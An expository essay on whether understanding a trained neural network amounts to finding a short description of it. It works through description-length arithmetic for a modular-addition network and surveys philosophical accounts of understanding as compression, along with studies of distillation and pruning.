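# Explaining a trained neural network by compressing what it has learned

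## What is known about a trained network, and how the length of a description is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by doing arithmetic with many stored numbers called weights. Programmers write a training procedure to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. The procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the trained weights carry out. One proposal in the field, which some philosophers also defend, is that understanding a trained network means finding a much shorter description that reproduces most of its behavior.

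Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that the code for a network that recognizes images or plays Go fits on a few computer screens, and that the people who write it and their students understand it. After training, anyone can read every weight and compute every intermediate quantity, so in one sense a complete description exists. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, "besides gesturing to a network's weights and elementary operations".

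The learned part of a language model is now far larger than the part people write. Karpathy's *microgpt* fits a small language model, including the code that trains it, into 200 lines of Python. The model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 first names to produce plausible new ones. Karpathy says everything beyond those 200 lines is efficiency. Modern language models have hundreds of billions of weights, so the code that people understand stays about the same length while the number of weights grows by a factor of tens of millions. Interpretability research has made some progress on understanding the weights, mostly in small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into simple pieces, many of which they could interpret. They judged that earlier work had made little progress on explaining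 how weights compute.

### What the weights do

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, during which the weights do not change. The network takes the input as a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple operation to the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list to the next stage. In a network that chooses among answers, the last list contains one score per possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score. The network's input–output function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, which one could obtain by running the forward pass on every possible input and recording each output. It does not describe how the network computes the outputs.

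For most networks that list would be too long to write out, but it is short for the network studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network saw 30% of them in training and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights.

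It is also one of the few networks whose workings researchers have largely recovered. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, where sums wrap around at a full turn, as hours do on a clock, so it never has to divide. The first matrix turns the inputs *a* and *b* into sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb* for five frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/113, each with a different value of *k*. The middle of the network combines these using the trigonometric identity cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and its counterpart for the sine. The last matrices then give each candidate answer *c* a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the five values of cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The network needs several frequencies because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a higher frequency gives a sharper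 peak at the correct answer but also several peaks at wrong answers, which adding different frequencies cancels. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing parts of the computation. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and without the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before.

### The proposal and its two questions

The proposal is that understanding a trained network means having a description from which one can regenerate the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs to a stated accuracy. The description must be much shorter than either the network's list of weights or a table of those outputs. The accuracy is called the description's fidelity, and a description that regenerates its target only approximately is called lossy.

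Such a description might lose almost nothing for a network that adds numbers, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any compact account could reproduce networks whose knowledge is as wide as a person's. Bushnaq and colleagues openly accept some loss. They leave out the parts of a network that hardly affect a given output, which makes their account far shorter but still mostly faithful, and they think the trade is usually worth it.

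The other question is whether a shorter description gives more understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, contrast Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, with an ingenious stenographer who rewrites the same catalog in shorthand. Both compress the catalog, but only Kepler advances our understanding of the heavens. Work on networks mostly assumes that compression brings understanding. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) is unusual in calling this a conjecture and in giving formal results that hold even if it is false.

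### Counting bits

The length of a description is measured in bits. A bit is a single 0 or 1, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, so that a receiver can tell which message was sent. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of encoding three symbols *a*, *b* and *c* as 0, 10 and 11. No string is the beginning of another, so the receiver can decode a sequence of them without separators. With *N* possibilities and strings of equal length, each possibility takes log₂ *N* bits. When some possibilities are more likely than others, a good code gives the likely ones shorter strings. It uses about −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*, a quantity also known as the outcome's surprise.

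Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measure description length as the number of bits one person must send to another. Alice and Bob both have a list of *n* inputs, but only Alice has the outputs, which she must send to Bob. If they have agreed only that each output is one of *K* possibilities, she must send *n* log₂ *K* bits. For the adding network, *n* is 12,769 and *K* is 113, so reporting everything the network does without using any pattern in it takes 6.82 bits per entry, or about 87,100 bits for the whole table. An entry can take a fractional number of bits because Alice encodes the table as one message and rounds up once, at the end.

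Alice can pay less if she has noticed one. She first sends a rule, M, and then whatever Bob needs to get from the rule's predictions to the actual outputs, D. This is a two-part code, and its length is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where the second term is the length of the residual, the cases or details that the rule does not cover. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the rule that makes the sum smallest. Grünwald illustrates it with curves drawn through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large deviations to list. A curve wiggly enough to pass through every point leaves none, but its coefficients take many bits. The smallest sum usually lies somewhere between. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point to the limiting case, a "rule" that is just a lookup table of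 the data. It brings the residual to zero, costs exactly as much as the data did, and so compresses nothing.

In machine learning papers, D usually stands for the correct answers in the training data and M for the network. Networks can look very wasteful by that count. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights, at the standard 32 bits each, take 32 million bits, about 200 times the number needed to send the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, without a network. At 32 bits per weight, the adding network takes about 7.3 million bits, more than 80 times the size of its own table. In interpretability research, D is instead what the network does, and M is the researcher's account of it.

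### Exact and lossy descriptions of the adding network

Suppose a version of this network gets 100 of the 12,769 sums wrong. The real network makes fewer errors. The 100 errors and the length given for the rule below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

The rule is "add, then take the remainder". In a small programming language, a program that runs through all the pairs and prints each answer might take 25 characters, or 200 bits. The residual has three parts. First, Alice sends the number of errors, which takes 14 bits. Second, she sends their places. Naming 100 places one at a time would take 13.6 bits each, or 1,364 in all. But their order does not matter, so she can number every possible set of 100 places and send the number of the right set. This takes the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 items from 12,769, about 839 bits. (*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*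 uses the same device for two-part codes in general.) Third, she sends the wrong answers. Each is one of the 112 values that the rule did not predict, so 100 of them take 681 bits. The residual is about 1,530 bits, and the rule and residual together take about 1,730 bits, a fiftieth of what the table takes.

| Description | What it contains | Bits | Outputs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 227,000 numbers at 32 bits each | 7,300,000 | 100% |
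| Table | 12,769 answers | 87,100 | 100% |
| Rule and full residual | the rule and 100 exceptions | 1,730 | 100% |
| Rule and half the residual | the rule and 50 exceptions | 1,020 | 99.6% |
| Rule alone | the rule | 200 | 99.2% |

An exact description has to include every mistake, because the mistakes are part of the network's behavior. Almost nine tenths of the 1,730 bits describe these mistakes, which make up less than 1% of that behavior. The rule alone is a very short, lossy description. It is what most people would want if they asked what the network does, but it is useless to someone who needs to know which sums to distrust.

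The residual also shows whether there is more to find. The figure of 839 bits assumes that the errors have no pattern. If all 100 of them fell on sums whose first number is 5, Alice could add a clause about that case to her rule, and listing where the errors occur would then take only about 55 bits. The clause would add far fewer bits than it saved, so the longer rule would be better under MDL. A rule can also shorten the description without being nearly right, since even one that failed on half of all sums would bring the total down to about 56,400 bits.

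All of these figures concern only the winning answer. The network produces 113 scores for each question, or about 1.44 million numbers in total, and a description that reproduced every score exactly would be much longer. Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores. Both the remainder rule and the circles are lossy accounts of this network, but the rule approximates the winning answers and the circles approximate the scores, so their percentages cannot be compared.

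### The shortest possible description

A two-part code needs some agreed stock of candidate rules. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that allows any rule a computer can follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and halts:

K(s) = min { length(p) : running p prints s }.

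Grünwald gives examples of strings of 10,000 bits. A string that repeats 0001 throughout can be printed by a one-line program, while one produced by tossing a coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant is negligible for very long strings but may matter for a rule of 200 bits.

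No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string, far below a million bits long, which is a contradiction. We can still find upper bounds, since K is no larger than the length of any program that prints the string. The 1,730 bits are such a bound for the adding network's table, up to the length of a decoder, and no general method could certify that nothing shorter exists. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe MDL as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. It allows only descriptions whose lengths people can work out, so, as Grünwald notes, it will miss some regularities.

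Most strings have no short description in any language, because there are too few short strings. At most one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than *k* bits, so fewer than one in a million can shrink by more than 20. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, extends this argument to programs. Seiller accepts that a network's full sequence of matrices specifies a computation, but denies that it is informative as an algorithm. An informative algorithm would be succinct, meaning that its size becomes a vanishing fraction of the program's as programs get larger, and Seiller regards having one as a strong form of explainability. The proportion of programs that have such an algorithm tends to zero. This is a reason to expect none for a network whose weights are picked at random. Training does not pick weights at random, so the result does not refute the compression proposal, but the proposal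 depends on training having put some regularity in the weights.

DeMoss and colleagues looked for that regularity in the weights of networks that do arithmetic modulo 113. Running an ordinary file compressor on the weights revealed very little, because weights contain a lot of random detail left over from their starting values and from training. So they first simplified each network by replacing its matrices with simpler approximations and rounding the numbers. They accepted a simplified version only if its error on the training data (its loss) changed by less than a set tolerance, then compressed the accepted versions and kept the smallest file. These files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the original weights directly. Their size rose while a network was memorizing its training examples and fell as it began to answer unseen questions correctly. Networks trained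 without any pressure toward simple weights never showed this fall. File size therefore reflects something about what the network has learned, but nobody could learn how the network adds by reading the file.

The weights also have a short, exact description. On hardware that always gives the same result for the same arithmetic, the training script, the data and the random seed together regenerate every weight. For the adding network, the data follow from a one-line rule, and a script as long as Karpathy's, at 40 characters a line, would take about 64,000 bits, under 1% of what the weights take. Blier and Ollivier measured a code that works on this principle. Alice sends a few labels, Bob trains a network on them, and Alice uses that partly trained network to encode the next batch in fewer bits. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels, and Alice never sends a weight. The 60,000 training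 labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, take 4,100 bits this way, compared with 199,000 in the plain code. Bob can then train on the full set and get the same network as Alice. He has a short, exact recipe for making the network, but he is no closer than Lillicrap and Kording were to explaining how it tells a 3 from an 8.

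## The philosophical case that to understand is to compress

The idea that a shorter description brings understanding is older than modern neural networks, and philosophers have defended weaker and stronger forms of it. The weaker form, which is about laws of nature, says that a good explanation leaves us with fewer facts we must accept without a reason. The stronger form says that understanding a thing is the same as having a short description of it. If that were right, Bob, who can rebuild Alice's digit-reading network from a short recipe, would understand the network.

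### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as given. The facts that remain can be as strange as quantum mechanics, as long as there are fewer of them. His example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From those laws one can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. That derivation alone would only replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law of diffusion, the heat capacities of gases, Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies, so we no longer have to accept each of these as a separate fact.

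This was meant to be an objective standard, since a count of independent facts does not depend on anyone's feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher Carl Hempel had been wary of tying explanation to understanding because a bad explanation can give people the feeling that they understand.

The number of laws depends on how one counts them, since anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman's remedy is to split a statement into parts wherever we could have grounds for accepting each part without having grounds for accepting the whole. The joined law then counts as four, while the laws of mechanics are supposed not to split. He admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to say about what makes grounds independent, and *Explanation = Unification?* argues that his use of this notion of independence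 faces serious objections. Counting bits instead of laws avoids the problem of joined laws, because writing four laws as one sentence doesn't make them shorter.

Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, also treated explanation as unification, but his version counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it and instructions for filling them. Classical genetics, an example he worked out later, has few laws that hold for all genes. What it has is a form of argument that geneticists use again and again: assign versions of a gene to the members of a family, work out the chances of passing each one on, and calculate which traits to expect in the offspring. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, if it has fewer patterns, and if each pattern is strict about what may fill the blanks. Without strictness, a single pattern so loose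 that every argument fits it would win. Kitcher left open how to trade these three against each other. (He also faces the objection, pressed in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, that unifying power cannot settle which of two facts explains the other.)

### From counting facts to counting bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone can find that description. He needed this test to defend the reality of beliefs. He illustrates it with six pictures of 900 dots each, which the same program drew as a row of five black bars with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture takes far fewer, because one can send the rule for the bars and a short list of exceptions. In the noisiest picture, listing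 the exceptions uses up everything the rule saves, and Dennett holds that it is then wrong to say the bars are still there but hidden.

That last condition matters in practice, because a failure to compress something may only mean that nobody has found the right code. Suppose noise has flipped 225 of the 900 dots. Naming the flipped dots one at a time takes about 2,200 bits, more than the 900 needed to record every dot directly, so someone who tried only this would conclude that there was no pattern. Numbering all the possible sets of 225 dots and giving the number of the right one, the method used earlier for the adding network's mistakes, takes about 725 bits, which leaves 175 for the rule.

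Dennett also explained why labelling the pictures A to F and sending a single letter would be cheating. The letter works only if the receiver already has the pictures, and a scheme with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. He also allowed descriptions that lose detail. For many purposes "bars with 25% noise" is all we want to transmit, and two pictures that fit this description then count as the same even if they differ in hundreds of dots.

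Compressibility may not be enough to make a pattern real. McAllister reads Dennett as also requiring projectability, meaning that the pattern must hold in unseen data. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behavior.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, extended the idea of compression from patterns to understanding. Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, described comprehension as explaining many facts with few assumptions. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, wrote, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" His argument comes from Leibniz, who noticed in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones. If laws can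 be as complicated as we like, there is always a law that fits, so finding one tells us nothing. Chaitin treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. A program that just prints them is no better than a lookup table, so a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts, and the amount of compression measures how well we understand them. Some facts have no theory shorter than themselves, and on this view there is nothing about them to comprehend.

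The claim that to understand is to compress is too strong as it stands. By Chaitin's measure, anyone who has the short script that trains the adding network understands its weights extremely well. A defender could answer that the script is a good theory of where the weights came from, but it still doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network adds.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* also equates understanding with compression, but makes it depend on what a person can do with the information in their head. He starts with a logic class. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts about logic than their teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher never memorized. The teacher can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts and some rules and heuristics. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding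 consists in this ability and doesn't merely result in it.

His final definition, UC*, compares how well two people understand an object in a given context. One understands it better to the extent that she has a representation and a process that together generate more information about it that is useful in that context, and do so from an accurate starting point with a shorter description. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant.

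The representation is what the person has stored, and the process is her ability to unpack it. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorized an entire soundness proof, which shows that a system of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician would have worked it out again. Both the representation and the process must belong to the person. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that prints predictions understands very little. This requirement excludes Bob's recipe, because his computer does all the unpacking.

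Requiring information to be useful in a given context excludes irrelevant facts. For example, being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't show that someone understands logic. The context determines what kind of information counts, and being able to produce more of it counts even if nobody needs it at the moment. The person must also know what is relevant, so they can't score highly by producing many facts without being able to pick out the ones that matter.

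Wilkenfeld is less committed to the accuracy clause, and would drop it if the arguments that falsehoods can provide understanding proved convincing. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning materials released, understood combustion.

He measures the length of the description with the two-part code, partly because it discourages overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as regularities. His example, like Grünwald's, is a curve through scattered points. Suppose 22 points roughly follow a quadratic curve. If listing every point's deviation from the quadratic takes more bits than a polynomial of degree ten does, he has to concede that the polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points. The quadratic is better only for someone who wants to understand how the points fit into the wider world. So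 under UC*, which account is best depends on which data the account has to cover.

Wilkenfeld argues that the definition needs to include length as well as usefulness because understanding is generative. It lets a person go from what she has to new cases, and it would be odd if generating one new consequence counted as much as generating whole new proofs. Once it matters how much a person can generate relative to how much she stores, compression matters too. The definition also only compares degrees of understanding. His six-year-old daughter hears that a meeting ran long and has some understanding of why he is late. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can get much more out of the same sentence and so understands better why he is late.

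### Compression as an effect of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same thing. In their view, to understand a domain is to have a mental model that preserves its structure, meaning what depends on what. Philosophers usually describe understanding in a similar way, as a grasp of connections. A person with such a mental model finds the domain less surprising and can therefore describe it in fewer bits. On this account, compression is a by-product of understanding, or its "representational shadow."

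*Compressing Graphs*, by Morales Carbonell, also combines compression with structure. It discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Georgi Gardiner that helps to show why one might want structure in the definition. Two robots have the same information about a topic, but one stores it as a list of statements and the other adds links between them. Gardiner thinks the robot with the links is better off, but links take up space, so its file could well be longer.

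Queloz and Beckmann state the aim of forming a mental model as making this sum as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λL(M).

This is the length of a two-part code, except that λ sets how much we care about the model being simple. With λ = 1 this is ordinary MDL. An extra clause that adds 50 bits to the model and saves 30 bits in encoding the data is not worth including at λ = 1, but it is at λ = 0.5. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying a particular culture to set it low. Ideally D would be future data, but people have only past data to fit their models to, and a high λ helps keep them from fitting accidental patterns in it.

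Their main example is the history of planetary astronomy. Brahe recorded where the planets were with unprecedented precision but could not predict where they would go. Kepler's three laws predicted positions to within a small fraction of a degree and replaced pages of coordinates with a few numbers, such as the size of an orbit and how far it departs from a circle. But Kepler could not explain why the planets moved this way. Newton's laws accounted for Kepler's and also covered moons, comets and tides. Kepler's laws do well if D contains only planetary positions, but Newton's give a much smaller total if D contains everything that falls or orbits. The total therefore provides a way to measure the unification Friedman described.

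Queloz and Beckmann name four pressures to explain why human understanding takes a form like three laws, when a complicated model might predict better. A model has to predict. It has to be small enough to remember and manipulate in thought. It has to be easy to demonstrate, because we use signs of understanding to decide whom to trust, as when a doctor briefly explains a diagnosis. And it has to be easy to transmit, because we also use those signs to decide whom to learn from. Finite memory alone would allow fairly messy models. Queloz and Beckmann think the need to demonstrate and teach pushes us further, toward a few principles that we can explain in a conversation. This is plausible, but they support it with examples, not measurements.

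Where prediction is the only strong pressure, they expect "opaque understanding", meaning a model that is very accurate but far too complicated to convey. They put large climate models and many of today's deep networks in this category. Some training procedures favor small weights, which is a kind of pressure toward simplicity, but no ordinary procedure rewards a network for being easy to explain to a person.

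### The argument, premise by premise

Without the examples, the argument that understanding leads to compression goes like this:

1. Someone who understands a domain has a model of how its parts depend on one another.
2. Such a model gives higher probability, on average, to what actually happens.
3. Probable outcomes take fewer bits to record.
4. With enough data, the savings exceed the cost of stating the model, so L(M) + L(D|M) is less than L(D), the length of the data in a plain code.

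Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematical link between probability and bits, but the condition about having enough data is easy to overlook. Queloz and Beckmann imagine reporting each hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 bits a day. Then someone discovers that a cold front brings exactly six hours of rain. If every day has one such spell, it can begin at any of 19 hours, and reporting which one takes about 4.2 bits. The rule saves almost 20 bits a day, so if it takes 200 bits to state, the total savings exceed its length on the eleventh day. Until then, the person who knows about cold fronts has a longer description than her neighbors, even though she understands the weather better.

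The argument also runs in only one direction, and Chaitin's identity needs the converse as well, that whatever compresses a domain does so by capturing how it works. Friedman gives a counterexample, though he was arguing against Hempel's view that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, and so shorten a record of the weather, without learning why the storm happened. Queloz and Beckmann can reply that the barometer rule captures real structure, but very little of it. A deeper model would also predict that forcing the needle down by hand brings no storm.

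Wilkenfeld has a separate argument, based on the limits of the mind. Any mental state that would be enough for a person to understand some vastly complicated thing either fits in her head or does not. If it fits, it is simpler than the thing. If it does not, it cannot be what we mean when we say that she understands. The argument shows that anyone who understands something too big for a human head has a simplified version of it, but not that anyone understands any particular big thing. We already say that some people understand heat or the economy, so the argument applies to those cases. Hardly anyone says this about a large neural network, and there may be no mental state that would be enough to understand one and also fits in a human head.

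### Hard cases

A program that makes .zip files compresses a novel without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the program does exploit some structure, namely repeated strings and frequent symbols. They cite work by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude generator of new data. Its output was noisy because its predictions relied on such shallow structure. This answer preserves the claim that all compression reflects some sensitivity to structure, but it makes the claim so broad that we can no longer use it to judge whether we have understood something.

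A stenographer can shorten Brahe's catalog by rewriting it in shorthand, and an astronomer can shorten it by using Kepler's laws. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the two compressions by what each can predict. Shorthand would also shorten other texts in Brahe's notation, but it cannot predict the position of Venus. Kepler's laws can, and they extend to planets that Brahe never saw. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because one can compress the same data by grasping quite different structures. This seems right, and it means that counting bits on one fixed dataset cannot distinguish the astronomer from the stenographer, so one has to test their descriptions on new data.

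Wilkenfeld raises a similar problem for his own view. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a student could remember a quick rule for the run and learn the rest by rote. She would have compressed the proof without understanding it any better. He replies that people hardly ever find such compressions useful, and that when they do, there is often something to understand. For example, storing patterns of color is usually a terrible way to understand a painting, but it may suit an artist who wants to know why the painting provokes a visceral reaction. This reply relies on a fact about unaided human memory, so it is less convincing when researchers search a network's weights with computers, which can find and store any number of rules about runs of symbols.

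Logic provides a case where the shorter theory is plainly harder to use. In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, the Sheffer stroke (↑, meaning "not both"), can define all the others, such as "and", "or" and "if". In 1917 Jean Nicod derived standard propositional logic from a single axiom written with it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this as an argument against unification, because the system is more unified but gives less understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that most of us could only memorize such a system by brute force, so it compresses nothing for us. Queloz and Beckmann reply that it shortens M but lengthens D. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and their version of "A if and only if B" needs eleven strokes, though another version has five. They add that for someone studying logic itself, the discovery that one connective is enough is a real advance.

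Their accounting does not quite settle the question, because someone who uses the stroke can define "or" once and write it normally from then on. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, and later formulas are no longer than before. Proving anything from Nicod's axiom is still hard because a proof takes so many steps, and description length does not count steps. Wilkenfeld mentions a comparison that supports this. Frege's system of logic used only "not" and "if", which are both familiar, yet the later natural deduction systems still seem like an advance in understanding. A short theory can take a lot of work to unpack, and that work matters for a human reader.

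Practical wisdom raises the opposite worry, that understanding is possible without compression. Aristotle's wise person judges particular cases well without applying explicit rules, and a chess grandmaster can often see that a position is good without being able to say why. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model may be tacit. The wise person has not stored every past dilemma in full, and she can judge new ones well, so she must have kept something more compact. They also widen "prediction" to include anticipating what a situation calls for. With both replies, the theory can account for nearly any case of skilled judgment, which makes it hard to test. And a grandmaster's tacit compression is no use to anyone who wants a description, because we cannot read it any more than we can read the weights of a chess-playing network.

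### The network's compression and ours

It is easy to confuse the way a language model compresses text with the way a researcher compresses the network to explain it. Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop today's language models, argues that a network able to predict the solution of a detective story must have grasped something about the crime. Even if he is right and the network understands the story, we are no closer to understanding the network.

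Much of the literature that applies these ideas to machine learning is about how networks compress their data. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, extend Wilkenfeld's account to AI systems. They point out that networks often perform better when their design lets them discard information selectively. They ask how such models can help people understand proteins and cells, and explicitly leave aside how people might understand the models' inner workings.

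How well a network compresses its data does not determine whether researchers succeed in compressing the network. Researchers have a short account of the adding network, even though it is far longer than the table of its answers. Large language models predict text well enough to compress it, but nobody has a short account of them. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding.

In the extreme case the two conflict. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. An elegant program has no exact description much shorter than itself, because that description, with a few instructions for unpacking and running it, would be a shorter program for the same output. So if training produced the shortest possible description of its data, any much shorter account of the resulting network would have to leave something out. The adding network is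 far from the shortest possible description of its data.

Astronomers can make new observations to test whether an account like Kepler's does more than record the old ones. A researcher studying the adding network has no new inputs to test an account on, because she can already look up the network's answer to every possible input. But she can change the network and check whether the account predicts what happens. The account in terms of angles on a circle predicts the effects of such changes, and its predictions held in Nanda and colleagues' ablations. The rule "add, then take the remainder" is much shorter and gets the answers right, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone removes part of the network.

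## Which thing is to be described: the function, the weights or the computation

Someone who asks for a shorter description of a trained network may want a short description of any one of four things:

- the training data, meaning the examples the network learned from and their correct answers
- the input–output function, or which output goes with each input
- the weights themselves
- the computation, meaning the intermediate results that lead from an input to an output, and how each depends on the ones before it

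These differ even in Nanda and colleagues' adding network, which memorized its training examples long before it could answer other questions. At that stage, the rule "add, then take the remainder" described the training data perfectly but the network's input–output function badly. By the end of training the rule described both, but it still didn't describe the computation. The network uses five frequencies, and another network could give the same answers using a different five. There are 56 to choose from (*k* and 113 − *k* give the same cosine), so stating which five a network uses takes about 22 bits, which are needed to describe its computation but not its function.

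The weights contain further detail that makes no difference to either. The middle stage of this network produces a list of 512 numbers. Shuffling that list, along with the weights into and out of it, would not change any answer or any step of the trigonometry. A plain list of the weights therefore uses about 3,900 bits to record an arbitrary order. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes a similar freedom in linear networks, the simplest kind. Many configurations of such a network compute the same function, and similar configurations can compute different functions, although training with a penalty on large weights removes this freedom.

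### Describing the data

A network's weights usually take far more bits than the labels it learned from, and compressing the weights did not change this. Blier and Ollivier reported in 2018 that weight files other researchers had heavily compressed still took more than 400,000 bits for MNIST and 14 million for CIFAR-10. Their own code, in which Bob retrains the network as the labels arrive, reduced CIFAR-10's labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, using a network that classified 93.3% of new images correctly. They concluded that having many weights does not stop a network from compressing its data.

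The 45,300 bits measure how well a learner of this kind can predict CIFAR-10's labels, and one can know the figure without knowing how the network gets from a picture to the word "frog". Networks can also learn randomly assigned labels, which no code can shorten. If the goal were to describe the data, there would be nothing to understand about such a network, even though it still computes an answer from each picture and one could study that computation.

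Blier and Ollivier did connect their code to the weights. They suggested that the code's total length, minus the length the labels would need if Bob had the finished network from the start, is the information about the labels that training has put into the weights. Yang and colleagues have since made this precise by proving that the difference is an upper bound on the length of a description of the weights, in a code that gives shorter strings to weights that the training procedure is more likely to produce. Bob still has to know the training procedure, and he ends up with a set of weights.

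### Describing the function with a smaller network

Engineers often compress a network's function by distillation, which means training a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's weights are then a shorter, lossy description of the teacher's function. DistilGPT-2, for example, imitates the language model GPT-2 with half as many layers and 82 million weights instead of 124 million, but its weights are no easier to read than GPT-2's.

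Much greater compression doesn't make a network understandable either. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that distillation and similar methods could not readily bring networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and that the results were in no meaningful sense understandable to people. At 32 bits each, 100,000 weights take 3.2 million bits, about as much as the text of a novel. People can read novels, so length can't be the only reason such a network is opaque.

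Distillation can also change the computation. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found this by comparing GPT-2 with its student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks for which other researchers had already worked out which parts of GPT-2 perform them. One task is to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. GPT-2 did this 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3%. GPT-2 compares the years in its tenth layer, which DistilGPT-2 does not have, but a component in DistilGPT-2's fifth layer attends to the words of the sentence in almost the same way (mean correlation 0.945).

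The other task is to complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 rated the right name more likely than the wrong one 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 did so 35.2% of the time, which is worse than chance, and it had no components that worked like the ones that pick out the right name in GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but have not tested, that DistilGPT-2 favors the name that appears twice. DistilGPT-2 still writes fluent text, so someone who used it as a description of GPT-2 could easily miss the difference.

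Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how the same pair of models continue a sequence of numbers. The student had merged several jobs into single components, dropped other components, and relied more heavily on the few that remained. Because copying a network's outputs is not enough to copy its computation, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes also rewarding the student during training for matching chosen internal components of the teacher. Students trained this way outperformed students that had copied only outputs.

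### Describing the weights with a smaller file

Pruning and rounding are two common ways to make a file of weights smaller. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) reports that it can cut the number of weights tenfold without reducing accuracy. Rounding keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely.

Removing connections from a network may not make it easier to understand. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned the image classifier GoogLeNet by various amounts and found no significant relationship between how much they removed and the network's score on an automatic measure of interpretability. This is weak evidence, because networks with extremely low accuracy could also score well, which casts doubt on the measure.

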